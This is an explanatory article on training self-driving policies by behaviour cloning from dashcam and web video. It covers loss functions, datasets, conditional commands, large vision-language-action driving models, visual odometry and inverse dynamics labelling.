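# Learning to Drive from Dashcam Video, and the Assumption That Recorded Human Actions Are Optimal

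## Recorded driving and the case for copying it

Behaviour cloning trains a self-driving system on recordings of people driving. A computer program takes the camera images from one moment of a drive, predicts what the driver did next, and is corrected when the prediction is wrong. After enough examples, the program can drive the car itself by making predictions from live images and using them as commands. The method is one of the oldest in automated driving and is a form of imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from examples of someone doing it. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, still rate it the most scalable source of training signal because logs of human driving are abundant.

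Much recorded driving comes from dashcams, which film the road but usually don't record the steering wheel or pedals. Anyone who wants to clone from this footage must first infer the driver's actions. Cloning then treats those actions as correct, which is a strong assumption to make about ordinary motorists.

### The terms, at a stop sign

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a junction with a stop sign. The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including the position and speed of the car, of the van on the main road and of the cyclist behind the hedge, and the grip of the road surface. No vehicle has access to all of that. It has only an *observation*, typically the latest camera image, perhaps a few earlier ones, the car's own speed, and an instruction from the navigation system. The instruction is needed because the view from the stop line is the same whether the car is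 about to turn left, turn right or go straight on. Guan and colleagues point out that the early cloned systems had no way to tell these cases apart.

An *action* is what the driver does with the car, such as steering or braking by a certain amount. Many recent systems instead output a planned path, a row of points for the next few seconds, which a separate controller follows. A *policy* is a rule that maps observations to actions. Here it is nearly always a neural network whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, θ. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) first defines a policy over states, then uses the observation where the state is unavailable, and warns that the missing information may reduce performance. Recent frames supply some of that information. For example, it takes two images of the van to show whether it is moving.

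A *demonstration* is a recording of a person driving that serves as an example, stored as pairs of observation and action. At ten samples a second, the last 40 metres before the stop line yield about sixty pairs. Behaviour cloning pools the pairs from all demonstrations, N of them, and searches for the θ that makes this average as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ( π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

Here oᵢ is an observation, aᵢ the action the driver took, π(oᵢ; θ) the action the policy outputs, and ℓ a measure of the mismatch between the two actions. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give squared error as the usual choice for ℓ when the action is a quantity such as a steering angle, and cross-entropy when it is one of a fixed set of options. Suppose a driver travelling at 50 km/h is 40 metres from the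 line and brakes at 2.4 metres per second squared, the rate needed to stop at the line. If the policy outputs 2.0, the squared error for that pair is 0.16. The training procedure then shifts θ slightly in the direction that lowers the average error, and repeats this many times.

People sometimes describe this as rewarding the policy for predicting the driver, which is fair as long as the reward is not mistaken for a measure of how good the driving was. The formula has no term for the sign, the line or the van, so a policy scores well by matching the driver even when the driver did not stop.

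### Three kinds of recording

The most complete recordings come from instrumented cars. Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school* (2025) describes one example, the L2D dataset. The company fitted 60 driving-school cars in 30 German cities with six cameras, satellite positioning and motion sensors, and read the speed, accelerator, brake, steering angle, gear and indicators directly from each car's internal data network (the CAN bus). One episode, which resembles the scene above, has the instruction to drive up to the stop sign and then, with right of way, merge with the traffic from the left. Such recordings include the driver's action at every moment, but collecting them requires a fleet of modified cars, and Yaak needed three years to collect this dataset.

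The standard collection of dashcam video with GPS and motion-sensor data is *BDD100K* (2018), from Berkeley, which has 100,000 clips of 40 seconds each, or roughly 1,100 hours. Tens of thousands of drivers uploaded the clips, which come from more than 50,000 rides in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and elsewhere. *Multi-modal Fusion Technology based on Vehicle Information* (2022) lists BDD100K as having GPS but no vehicle-bus data or control actions. So the recording shows the car's path and falling speed at the stop sign, but not whether the driver braked or just lifted a foot off the accelerator. The path is enough for many purposes, and a Berkeley group trained a policy on dashcam footage with this kind of sensor data.

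The third kind is bare video from the web. *GHOST* (Frelek, Patil and colleagues, 2026) conservatively estimates that YouTube has hundreds of thousands of hours of dashcam footage, which would be a few hundred times the size of BDD100K. The footage has no labels, nobody has measured the cameras' lenses or mounting, and some of it has watermarks and fades between scenes. Images from a single camera are enough to reconstruct the shape of the car's path, but not its length in metres unless something in the scene has a known size. Strong, Chang and colleagues (2026) train on YouTube driving video in *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift*, and note that most other work still relies heavily on labelled data, including recorded expert actions.

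### Why copy at all

The obvious alternative is to write the rules down. Even the rule for the stop sign (stop, look, go when clear) is hard to write in full, because it has to specify where to stop if a parked lorry hides the main road, how far to creep forward for a better view, and how large a gap in the traffic counts as clear. Before applying the rule, the program has to find the sign and the line in an array of pixels. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA (2016) wrote that their main motive was to avoid both hand-picked features, such as lane markings and guard rails, and the "if, then, else" rules that engineers would build on them.

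A second alternative is reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward, so someone has to express good driving as a number. Rahmani and colleagues report that simple rewards can produce unintended behaviour, while elaborate ones are hard to tune. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a sensible-looking score can go wrong. It audits the comfort score of Bench2Drive, a widely used simulator benchmark for driving models. The score splits each drive into one-second pieces and counts those free of harsh movement, so a stopped car always passes. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated with time spent standing still at r = 0.97, and the models that got stuck most often ranked as the most comfortable. Bench2Drive uses this score for evaluation, but a policy trained to maximise it would have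 a strong incentive to stay still.

Learning to drive by trial and error involves millions of errors, which would injure people on public roads. This argument for copying human drivers has lost some of its force because the trials can now take place in simulation. *DriveZero* (2026) trains a driving policy from scratch, without human demonstrations, in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. The method still depends on a reward written by its designers, and it builds its worlds from logs of real traffic. Copying human drivers requires no reward or simulator, only recordings that already exist.

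The idea of copying recorded driving goes back to ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, which Pomerleau presented in *ALVINN* (1989), did not learn from a human driver. He trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the curvature that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead, and it drove 400 metres through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau's follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), trained a network to copy a person, using the current camera image as the input and the direction in which the person was steering at that moment as the target. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, the network could follow a road at up to 20, the van's top speed. A quarter of a century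 later, Bojarski and colleagues took the same approach with far more data and computing power. They mounted three cameras behind the windscreen, logged the steering angle from the CAN bus, gathered about 72 hours of driving, and trained a network of some 250,000 parameters to steer from a single camera. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another. Both networks output only steering, so neither could have handled a stop sign by itself.

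### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

There are two ways to test a copied policy. *Open-loop* testing plays back recordings left out of the training data and measures how much the policy's outputs differ from the driver's actions. It needs few resources and is repeatable, but the policy's outputs don't affect what happens in the recording. If the policy brakes too gently before the stop sign, the next frame still comes from the human's car, which braked properly. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop tests therefore cannot measure how errors build up or the policy's ability to recover from them.

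In *closed-loop* testing, the policy drives the car, so each new observation depends on its earlier actions. If it keeps braking at 2.0 metres per second squared instead of 2.4, the car stops about eight metres past the line, in the path of the van, unless the policy brakes harder in time. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues call closed-loop testing the more faithful measure and add that safety confines it to simulation. This is true of most published work, but NVIDIA has run tests on the road.

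NVIDIA also built an early simulator from recorded video. It gave the network a frame, fed the resulting steering command into a model of the car's motion, and warped the next recorded frame to approximate the view from the car's new position. When the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator reset its position and counted the intervention as six seconds of non-autonomous driving. Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore gave a score of 90% autonomy. The warping treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and trees.

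### The argument in four premises

The case for driving by imitation is that people drive competently, there are many recordings of them driving, and a network can learn to reproduce what they did, so the network will drive competently too. This conclusion follows only if four things are true.

1. **The footage is enough to recover the driver's actions.** In an instrumented car this is close to trivial. For the rest it takes inference, and large collections of driving video often lack labels for what the driver was doing, as *Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video* (2026) notes; its own labels draw on vehicle signals, position data, maps and captions, whichever a dataset happens to have.

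2. **The policy's input contains what the driver responded to.** The driver at the stop sign may have waited for a motorcycle that was audible before it was visible. NVIDIA's engineers had this worry at the outset: *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) lists among the project's questions whether steering commands paired with road video "contain enough information" to learn to steer.

3. **A small error on recordings means a small error when driving.** Pomerleau doubted this from the start, and wrote in 1989 that a network must see how to recover from mistakes as well as examples of accurate driving. One of his later networks also learned to steer by a ditch on the right of a dirt road. It drove well in that direction and swerved from side to side in the other, with the ditch now on the left. Recent evidence is mixed. *LaWanle* (2026) cites findings that open-loop and closed-loop scores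 rank planners differently, and that a cloned policy's errors compound once it leaves the situations its driver was in. Against that, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites a Waymo result in which the two kinds of score track each other closely as data and computing power grow, so long as the comparison stays within one family of models.

4. **The recorded action was the right one.** Santana states this openly as an assumption of behaviour cloning, that "the expert acts optimally". Yaak makes it a property of the data: it considers its driving instructors' driving optimal and its learners' not. Guan and colleagues disagree about recorded paths in general, and describe such a path as one driver's way of handling one particular course of events. Pomerleau allowed for lapses. In his *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* he replaced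 some training examples at random, to keep the driver's momentary steering mistakes from piling up in the set.

Any one of the four premises can fail while the other three hold. A driver might slow to 8 km/h at a stop sign, see an empty road and roll through. If the car logs every pedal movement, the cameras show everything the driver took into account, and the trained policy reproduces the manoeuvre faithfully in closed loop, then premises 1 to 3 hold, but the trained car rolls through stop signs. An exemplary driver might instead have only an old dashcam, so the driver's actions have to be reconstructed from the video. If the reconstruction gets the scale wrong by a fifth, every braking label is also wrong by a fifth, however good the driver is.

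The remedies are separate for the same reason. Better sensors help with the first premise and often with the second, and practice in a simulator helps with the third. Neither helps with the fourth, because a model that copies the driver more accurately also repeats the driver's mistakes more reliably.

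## How a driving policy is cloned from dashcam footage

NVIDIA's 2016 network copied steering angles, so its training data had to come from cars with a connection to the CAN bus. Xu, Gao and colleagues at Berkeley (2016) removed this requirement in *End-to-end Learning of Driving Models from Large-scale Video Datasets* by training a network to predict how the car would move next rather than how the driver would work the controls. A phone can record the movement of any make of car, so ordinary motorists could supply the examples.

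### From clips to training examples

The dashcam company Nexar provided over 10,000 hours of footage. The largest comparable public collection had 214 hours, all from Oxford. Each clip came with readings from a phone's GPS and motion sensors, which together give the car's course and speed. The labels come from these readings. Video without sensor readings needs an extra inference step, covered in the next section.

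The experiments used 21,808 clips of about 40 seconds for training, 1,470 for validation and 3,561 for testing. Xu and colleagues trimmed every clip to 36 seconds and kept three frames per second, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. This left 108 frames per clip and about 218 hours of driving for training, roughly 2% of the full collection.

Each frame then becomes one example. The input is that frame and the ones before it, and the target is what the car did over the next third of a second, labeled as "straight", "stop", "turn left" or "turn right". As the driver slowed for the stop sign in the previous section, the label would change from "straight" to "stop". Gentle and hard braking would get the same label.

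The network has two parts. An image encoder, which other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs, turns each frame into a grid of numbers describing what is where. A recurrent network combines those numbers with a memory of the earlier frames, which consists of 64 numbers updated at every step. A final layer converts the memory into four probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts both parts together, so the encoder also adapts to dashcam footage.

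This arrangement handles small objects poorly. A distant red light covers very few pixels, and the only sign that it matters is that the car later stops. In a test with just 1,000 clips, Xu and colleagues gave the encoder a second task, labelling every pixel in a separate set of street images by object type. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.4%, and the network trained on both tasks picked out a distant red light that the network without the second task had missed.

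Xu and colleagues left for later the step of converting a predicted motion, such as "stop", into a command for a particular car, such as pressure on its brake pedal. They also state that "the policy is never actually executed in the real world or simulation", so all their results are open-loop.

### Scoring the predictions

Xu and colleagues thought their network was more like a language model than a robot controller, since it never drove. A language model uses the words so far to give a probability for every possible next word, and their network uses the frames so far to do the same for every possible next motion. Training raises the probability of whichever word or motion came next in the training data.

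Write F(s, a) for the probability the network gives to action a in situation s. For a clip with t frames, in which the driver took the actions a₁ to aₜ, the loss is

L = −(1/t) · Σ log F(sᵢ, aᵢ)

This is the cross-entropy loss. It reaches zero only if the network gave every one of the driver's actions a probability of 1. *Perplexity*, a measure borrowed from language modelling, is the exponential of the same quantity:

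perplexity = exp(L)

Suppose the network gives the driver's actions in three successive frames the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.22 and 2.30, their average is 0.88, and the perplexity is about 2.4. The network was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.4 equally likely actions. A network that gave each of the four actions a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of exactly 4.

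Most of the loss in this example comes from the third frame. Cross-entropy penalizes a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one. If the network had given the driver's action in that frame a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would have been 5.2. Accuracy would be two out of three in both cases, because it only counts how often the most probable action was the driver's.

On the test clips, guessing at random in proportion to how common each action is was right 42.1% of the time. A network that received only the car's previous speed, and no images, reached 80.1%. A single image without the speed gave 82.0%, and the best model, which combined nine frames covering three seconds, gave 84.6%, with a perplexity of about 1.5. The recurrent version was almost as good at 84.5%. (Why speed alone does so well is a matter for the section on hidden causes.)

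Nobody should expect 100% accuracy, because the network has no information about where the driver wants to go. Some of its uncertainty was also reasonable. As a car approached a stationary vehicle, the network at first assigned about equal probability to going and stopping, then more to stopping as the gap closed.

### What a policy copies when drivers differ

Two good drivers in the same situation may do different things, and the loss function determines what the policy makes of that. Suppose there is an obstacle in the road. Half of the drivers pass it one metre to the left of its centre and half one metre to the right. If the policy outputs a single number x, the distance to the right, its average squared error is

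½(x − 1)² + ½(x + 1)² = x² + 1

This is smallest at x = 0, where the loss is 1 and the car drives straight into the obstacle. Either of the paths that people drove has a loss of 2. More data won't help, because the prediction that minimizes squared error is always the average of what the drivers did. Absolute error is little better, because it gives every path between the two the same loss, including the one that hits the obstacle.

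KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which describes a driving policy released with its full training recipe, warns that the problem occurs in practice at forks and junctions, where the averaged path runs between the lanes.

A policy trained with cross-entropy learns the proportion of drivers who take each action. Suppose 70% of drivers roll through a certain stop sign and 30% stop. If the policy gives rolling a probability p, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. The policy then rolls through every time if it always takes the most probable action, or 70% of the time if it samples from its probabilities. If it were trained with squared error on the speed at the line, and the rollers crossed at 8 km/h, it would learn to cross at the average speed of 5.6 km/h, which none of the drivers did.

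Developers can change the proportions of different actions in the training data by giving some examples more weight. When Xu and colleagues weighted rare actions more heavily, their network predicted turns and other rare actions more often, but its perplexity didn't improve, so they dropped the idea. Other groups have kept it, with good reason, because most recorded driving is more or less straight. A policy trained this way no longer reproduces drivers' actions in the proportions recorded.

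### Bins and sampled paths

To train a network with cross-entropy on a continuous quantity such as steering, researchers can divide the range into bins and have the network give each bin a probability. Xu and colleagues did this for the rate at which the car turns, using 180 bins. Bins one degree wide performed worst, and the best results came from bins that each held an equal share of the training data, presumably because these are narrow near straight ahead, where drivers make most of their small corrections.

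In the obstacle example, the network would put half of the probability in a bin on the left, half in a bin on the right, and almost none between. Xu and colleagues show a real case. As a car began to turn left at a junction, their network gave a high probability to turning further, a small one to going straight, and close to zero to the directions in the middle, which led into a wall. The car must then choose one of the peaks in probability, because averaging over the bins would steer it into the wall.

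Bins get unwieldy when the output is a whole path with dozens of numbers. Many current systems use *flow matching* instead, which learns to turn random noise into a plausible path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) sets out the version in NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. During training, the program takes the driver's recorded action a, draws random noise ε, and blends the two:

z = (1 − t) · ε + t · a

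Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives z, t and a representation of the scene, and learns to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the driver's action. To generate an action when driving, it starts with new noise and moves in the predicted direction in small steps, ten by default in the first Alpamayo model.

z contains a clue to which way the driver went, and the clue gets stronger as t rises. Matching a − ε as closely as possible would otherwise lead the network to average the drivers' choices, but near the end of the process there is almost nothing left to average. In the obstacle example, an ideally trained network would turn any starting number above zero into a pass on the right and any number below zero into a pass on the left. Running the network from several starting numbers gives several proposed paths.

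Such proposals complicate the scoring. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first of these models, samples six paths and scores only the one closest to what the driver did. This avoids penalizing a policy just because its first path passes the obstacle on the opposite side from the driver's. But a policy can also score well when the other five paths are bad, and the car might have followed any of them.

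### Telling the policy where to go

Much of the disagreement between drivers comes from their different destinations, and Pomerleau had already seen the effect in ALVINN. At a fork, the network could output two very different directions at once, and the steering often swung between them.

Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, put the matter in a formula. Ordinary cloning assumes that the driver's action depends only on the observation, a = E(o). In fact it is a = E(o, h), where h stands for everything in the driver's head, including the destination. Their remedy was to give the policy a piece of h in the form of a command c, and to minimise

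Σ ℓ( F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

The loss ℓ was the squared error on steering and acceleration. The four commands were to follow the road, or to go left, right or straight on at the next junction. A person drove for two hours in one town of the CARLA driving simulator and, when approaching a junction, pressed a button on the steering wheel to record the command.

The obvious design feeds the command in alongside the image, but the network can ignore it. Codevilla and colleagues therefore also built a branched network, which has a separate set of output layers for each command and uses the command to select among them. They gave each policy 50 journeys in the training town, with start and destination at least a kilometre apart. The policy without commands finished 20% of them in time, compared with 78% for the one with the command as an extra input and 88% for the branched one. In a second town, unseen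 in training, the figures were 26% without commands and 64% with branches.

A policy that received an arrow pointing towards the destination, instead of commands, had a success rate of only 24% in the first town. It eventually left the road to take a short cut. So the extra input has to distinguish between drivers at the moment they decide.

These successes have limits. In the training town, the policy without commands drove further between infractions than the branched one, 5.8 km against 2.3 km, because it was free to take the easiest exit at every junction. *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) reports that the branched network needed extra code at run time to smooth its turns and keep the car from stopping. The human driver in the simulator tried to avoid collisions but ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so the policy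 had no examples of obeying them, and a success rate based on arrival does not show whether it did.

Commands also don't solve the obstacle example, because drivers who pass on the left and drivers who pass on the right are all following the road and therefore share a command. A squared-error policy given that command still hits the obstacle, so current systems tend to combine a route input with an output that can represent several paths.

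Adding the route input still reduced the open-loop error over six seconds from 1.00 to 0.85 metres in the smallest version of Alpamayo-R1, before any fine-tuning. KE:SAI uses up to three points on the intended route, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. It reports that following the points is easier than interpreting the images, so a policy can learn to steer towards a point, even one that lies off the road. Its recipe therefore withholds all the points from about three-quarters of the examples in the last stage of training.

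Drivers with dashcams don't record which way they are about to turn, but a program can add the turn command afterwards, based on the path the car took. The London company Wayve did this with its own recordings in 2019.

### Cloning at industrial scale

Hawke, Shen and colleagues at Wayve (2019) describe the company's early method in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*. They trained a policy on 27 hours of driving by eight people, who chose their own routes through a European city and were given no instructions on how to drive. The policy output a speed and a steering angle, each with a slope showing how it would change over the next second. The loss was the squared difference between these predictions and what the driver then did. They balanced the training examples across steering angles and speeds.

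Hawke and colleagues then let the policy drive on public streets with a safety driver. The single-camera version averaged 222 metres between interventions. Removing a quarter of the training data reduced that to 154 metres, and removing half reduced it to 67. Results like these were a strong reason to collect more footage, although Hawke and colleagues attributed the decline as much to less varied data as to fewer hours of it.

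The collections have since grown by a factor of thousands. Alpamayo-R1 was trained on 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. The model card for its successor, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), lists roughly 115,000 hours, all with a record of the car's motion. The recordings come from sensor-equipped cars with several cameras, not from motorists' phones.

The amount of footage isn't all that matters, though. KE:SAI trained a much smaller network on about 1,800 hours of public data, using only the front camera, in less than a day on a single eight-processor machine. In NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, the network outperformed both Alpamayo 1 (formerly Alpamayo-R1) and version 1.5. KE:SAI also thinks it likely that NVIDIA selected its 80,000 hours from more than a million, so the choice of footage may matter a good deal.

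The output has also changed. Xu and colleagues predicted a third of a second ahead, during which a car at 50 km/h travels less than five metres. Alpamayo 2 Super outputs 64 points spanning 6.4 seconds, long enough to cover the whole 40-metre stop at the junction. Because it outputs a path, the policy doesn't have to learn how a particular car responds to its pedals.

The points still have to form a path that a car can drive. Alpamayo-R1 was first trained to predict positions directly, but sensor noise in the recorded positions interfered with training. It is now trained on an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second, calculated from the recorded paths in a way that smooths out the noise. The labels therefore come from the car's path rather than its pedals, as they did for Xu and colleagues.

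The comparison with language models has become literal. Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model, a network that handles images and text and has been extended to output actions. Its developers divide acceleration and curvature into bins, treat each bin as a word in the network's vocabulary, and train with cross-entropy on sequences of 128 such words, two for each point on the path. When the car drives, a flow-matching component produces the path instead, because generating 128 words one at a time is too slow. AutoVLA, a research model described in *ReactBench-AD* (2026), has no such component and writes each path as a sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 2,048 actions.

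Tesla publishes less about its method. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software reached ordinary customers in January 2024. According to the release notes, as reported in 42how's trade-press article *End-to-End*, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. Tesla says on its website, in *The Future of Transport*, that it trains the software on "billions of miles" of real-world driving data and on the equivalent of over 100 years of driving scenarios from a fleet of more than six million vehicles. These can't be two measures of the same footage, since covering even one billion miles in 100 years would require an average speed of over 1,100 miles per hour. The 100 years may be a selection from the larger pool. Tesla doesn't say there how it selects footage or what loss it uses. The software still requires a driver's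 active supervision.

Wayve still trains a single network to go from sensor data to driving decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). The company says it has tested the system in hundreds of cities without mapping them first. Its larger rival Waymo, which sells driverless rides in about a dozen cities, combines end-to-end learning with hand-written rules and maps. Waymo told the reporter, "End-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale."

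NVIDIA now follows cloning with reinforcement learning. The Alpamayo-R1 paper calls imitation "only a proxy" for the real aim, which it takes to be the reward the human expert was pursuing. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that practice in a closed-loop simulator improved the driving of a smaller model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, by 48.9% over the best version without it. The reinforcement learning stage still relies partly on human driving, because the score that Alpamayo-R1's developers use for its paths penalises distance from the path the human drove, as well as collisions and jerky movement.

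## Recovering the driver's actions from video

Most driving video on the web lacks the GPS and motion readings that Xu and colleagues used as labels, so the labels have to be inferred from the video itself. How well this works depends on how an action is defined.

### Pedals, motion and intention

Suppose a clip shows a car slowing from 50 to 45 km/h in just under three seconds. One could describe the driver's action as a *control input*, such as a light press on the brake pedal; as *egomotion*, the movement of the car that carries the camera, here a deceleration of about 0.5 metres per second squared; or as the intended *manoeuvre*, such as making room for a cyclist.

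Video is most informative about the car's own motion, or egomotion. Like a GPS trace, it doesn't show how the driver used the pedals. If the car slows, the driver might have braked, lifted off the accelerator, or held it still while the road began to climb. (A 5% gradient slows a car by about 0.5 m/s every second.) *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that inferring actions from their results is difficult in general, because several actions may have similar outcomes. Steering is easier to recover, since a car's path through a bend largely determines the angle of its front wheels, but the angle also depends on the distance between the car's axles. On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, a small car with 2.6 metres between its axles needs a wheel angle of about 7.4 degrees, and a van with 3.6 metres needs about 10.2.

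*Learning by Watching* (2021) trains a policy on the behaviour of the other cars around an instrumented vehicle. It found that inferring steering, throttle and brake from the motion of those cars was "ill-posed" in practice. It instead used waypoints, the successive positions that each car passes through, which describe its motion unambiguously.

Many current policies output a path and leave the pedals to a controller, so they lose little by learning from paths alone. A path omits some of what careful drivers do, such as moving a foot over the brake when a ball rolls into the road. But for most purposes, the first premise depends on whether video can yield an accurate path.

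### From frames to a path

*Visual odometry* estimates egomotion from successive video frames. A classical program picks out distinctive points in one frame, such as the corner of a window, and looks for the same points in the next. It then searches for the camera rotation and movement that would explain how the points shifted. It combines these frame-to-frame motions into the car's path, then adjusts the path and the positions of the points to fit all the frames at once.

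With a single camera, the result has no definite size. On a flat road, a mark at distance Z ahead of a level camera appears below the horizon by

y = f · h / Z

pixels, where h is the camera's height above the road and f is the focal length of the lens, expressed in pixels. Let f be 1,200, roughly the value for an iPhone 5. A camera 1.2 metres above the road, travelling at 10 metres per second, films a crack 12 metres ahead. The crack appears 120 pixels below the horizon. A tenth of a second later it is 11 metres away and appears 131 pixels below. Now put the camera 1.8 metres up, as in a van, and let it travel at 15 metres per second towards a crack 18 metres ahead. The crack again appears 120 pixels below the horizon, and a tenth of a second later, at 16.5 metres, it appears 131 pixels below.

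The same holds for every other mark on the road, because only the ratios of the lengths affect the image. The footage therefore fits a car at 36 km/h and a van at 54 km/h equally well, and more frames of the same road surface won't help tell them apart. Someone who assumes a camera height of 1.2 metres when it was 1.8 will underestimate every speed, distance and rate of braking by a third.

Some quantities don't depend on scale, such as the angle the car turned through and the time it would take to reach the crack at constant speed, which is 1.2 seconds in both cases. A stopped car also has zero speed at any scale. So video alone can in principle show whether a driver stopped at a stop sign, but not whether a driver who failed to stop rolled through at 8 km/h or 12 km/h.

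To determine the scale, a program needs one known length or speed. GPS readings or the camera's height above the road can supply it. A neural network can instead learn the usual sizes of cars and lanes and estimate the scale from those, though the estimate will be inaccurate where lanes are unusually wide or narrow.

### Reconstructing dashcam paths at Berkeley

In the Berkeley doctoral thesis *End to End Learning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Gao (2019) tested visual odometry on the kind of dashcam footage that Gao, Xu and colleagues had used to train their policy. The clips came from iPhones and had 1,200 frames each. Some shook badly on rough roads, and phone cameras record each frame line by line, which distorts the picture at high speed.

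Nobody had measured the individual cameras, so Gao used one approximate calibration, taken from an iPhone 5, for all of them. An error in the focal length distorts the estimated turns. When a car turns by 5 degrees, a distant object straight ahead shifts by about 105 pixels if the focal length is 1,200 pixels. A program that assumes 1,000 calculates a turn of 6 degrees from the same shift. The error is similar at every bend, so over a long drive the reconstructed path can end up pointing in quite the wrong direction.

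Moving traffic caused more trouble. Visual odometry assumes that the points it tracks are fixed to the ground, but a lorry in the next lane can fill much of the frame and has plenty of lettering and edges to track. If the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the lorry at 13, a program that treats the lorry as stationary will estimate the car's speed at 2 metres per second. To avoid this, the thesis used a network to label the pixels in every frame by type of object, and discarded all points on vehicles, on pedestrians and in the sky. This also discarded parked cars, which would have been good landmarks. Trying to train the network to tell parked vehicles from moving ones brought no significant improvement.

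On eight randomly chosen clips, the filtered method reconstructed all 1,200 frames of seven and first failed after 1,078 frames of the eighth, which contained a long stop. ORB-SLAM, a widely used program without the filter, reconstructed one clip in full. Libviso2, which its developers had tuned for driving, reconstructed four in full but failed from the first frame of a highway clip with large vehicles nearby.

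These results suggest that the reconstruction is robust, but they are much weaker evidence that it is accurate. A reconstruction counted as a failure if the program lost track of the scene, or if its path strayed more than 10 metres or 30 degrees from the GPS path. A path could pass this test and still put the car eight metres beyond a stop line. A stricter test would have made little sense, because the GPS itself was unreliable. In one clip the driver reversed, then moved to the other side of the road and drove off. The video reconstruction recovered this manoeuvre, but the path from GPS and motion sensors omitted it. That path also missed lane changes, so policies trained on labels from such sensors have presumably learned from some incorrect labels.

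GPS and video have complementary faults, and Gao combined them by pulling the reconstruction gently towards the GPS positions. The GPS supplies the absolute scale and keeps the reconstruction from drifting over the clip, while the video supplies the detail. For dashcam footage with sensor data, this comes close to satisfying the first premise.

Web video lacks GPS data and has often been edited. A cut makes the car appear to jump impossibly far between frames, and time-lapse footage makes it appear to move faster than it did. A channel's watermark stays in place while the road moves past, so tracking the watermark's edges gives false evidence that the car is standing still. Some of these problems are easing. According to Strong and colleagues, recent networks can infer egomotion and the three-dimensional shape of the scene in a single pass.

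### Working back from the result

An *inverse dynamics model* takes a more direct route to the driver's actions. Instead of reconstructing the geometry, it learns from labelled examples which action usually goes with which change between frames. It resembles a policy, except for what it receives as input:

policy: π( aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ )

inverse dynamics model: p( aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T )

The policy has to predict the action aₜ from observations up to time t, while the inverse dynamics model also receives the later observations, up to the last frame, o_T. For example, to predict whether a driver 60 metres from a stop sign will brake in the next second, a policy must have learned something about signs, traffic and drivers' habits. An inverse dynamics model has the video of that second, so it only has to detect whether the car slowed down. The later frames aren't available when a car is driving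 itself, so an inverse dynamics model can label recordings but can't drive.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) showed how much this difference matters in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. Hired players recorded 1,962 hours of play with a log of every keypress and mouse movement. An inverse dynamics model trained on these hours predicted keypresses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements on recordings left out of its training. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy did to reach similar accuracy, and as few as 100 labelled hours were enough to train a fairly good one.

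The next step was to label video from the web. A search found about 270,000 hours, but many of them had channel logos, the player's face in a corner, or the wrong version of the game. Baker and colleagues had people sort 8,800 images into clean and unclean, trained a filter on them, and kept about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled these with actions, and behaviour cloning on the labels produced a policy that could chop down trees, swim, and make a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 50 seconds. But it made only 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the hired players. After further training by reinforcement learning, it could make diamond tools, which no program had done before with an ordinary mouse and keyboard.

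Actions are harder to recover from driving video than from Minecraft video because the effect of a pedal depends on the car, the load, the tyres and the slope, and the camera's lens may be unknown. In Minecraft, fixed rules turn each input into motion in the same way for every player.

Zhang, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Learning to Drive by Watching YouTube Videos*, applied this approach to real driving footage. They trained their inverse dynamics model on nuScenes, a research dataset with recorded steering, then used it to label 134 YouTube videos from 68 cities, totaling over 120 hours. The model took *optical flow*, a map of how far each part of the picture moved between frames, as input instead of the frames themselves. Flow leaves out lighting and weather, which are irrelevant to how the driver steered. On a steering scale from 0 to 1, the average error on nuScenes was 0.04 with flow and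 0.10 with ordinary images.

That error was measured on nuScenes footage, not on YouTube videos, for which the true steering is unknown. Cars also drive nearly straight most of the time, so a low average error is weak evidence that the model is accurate on sharp turns. The model labels only steering, so its labels don't show whether a driver braked.

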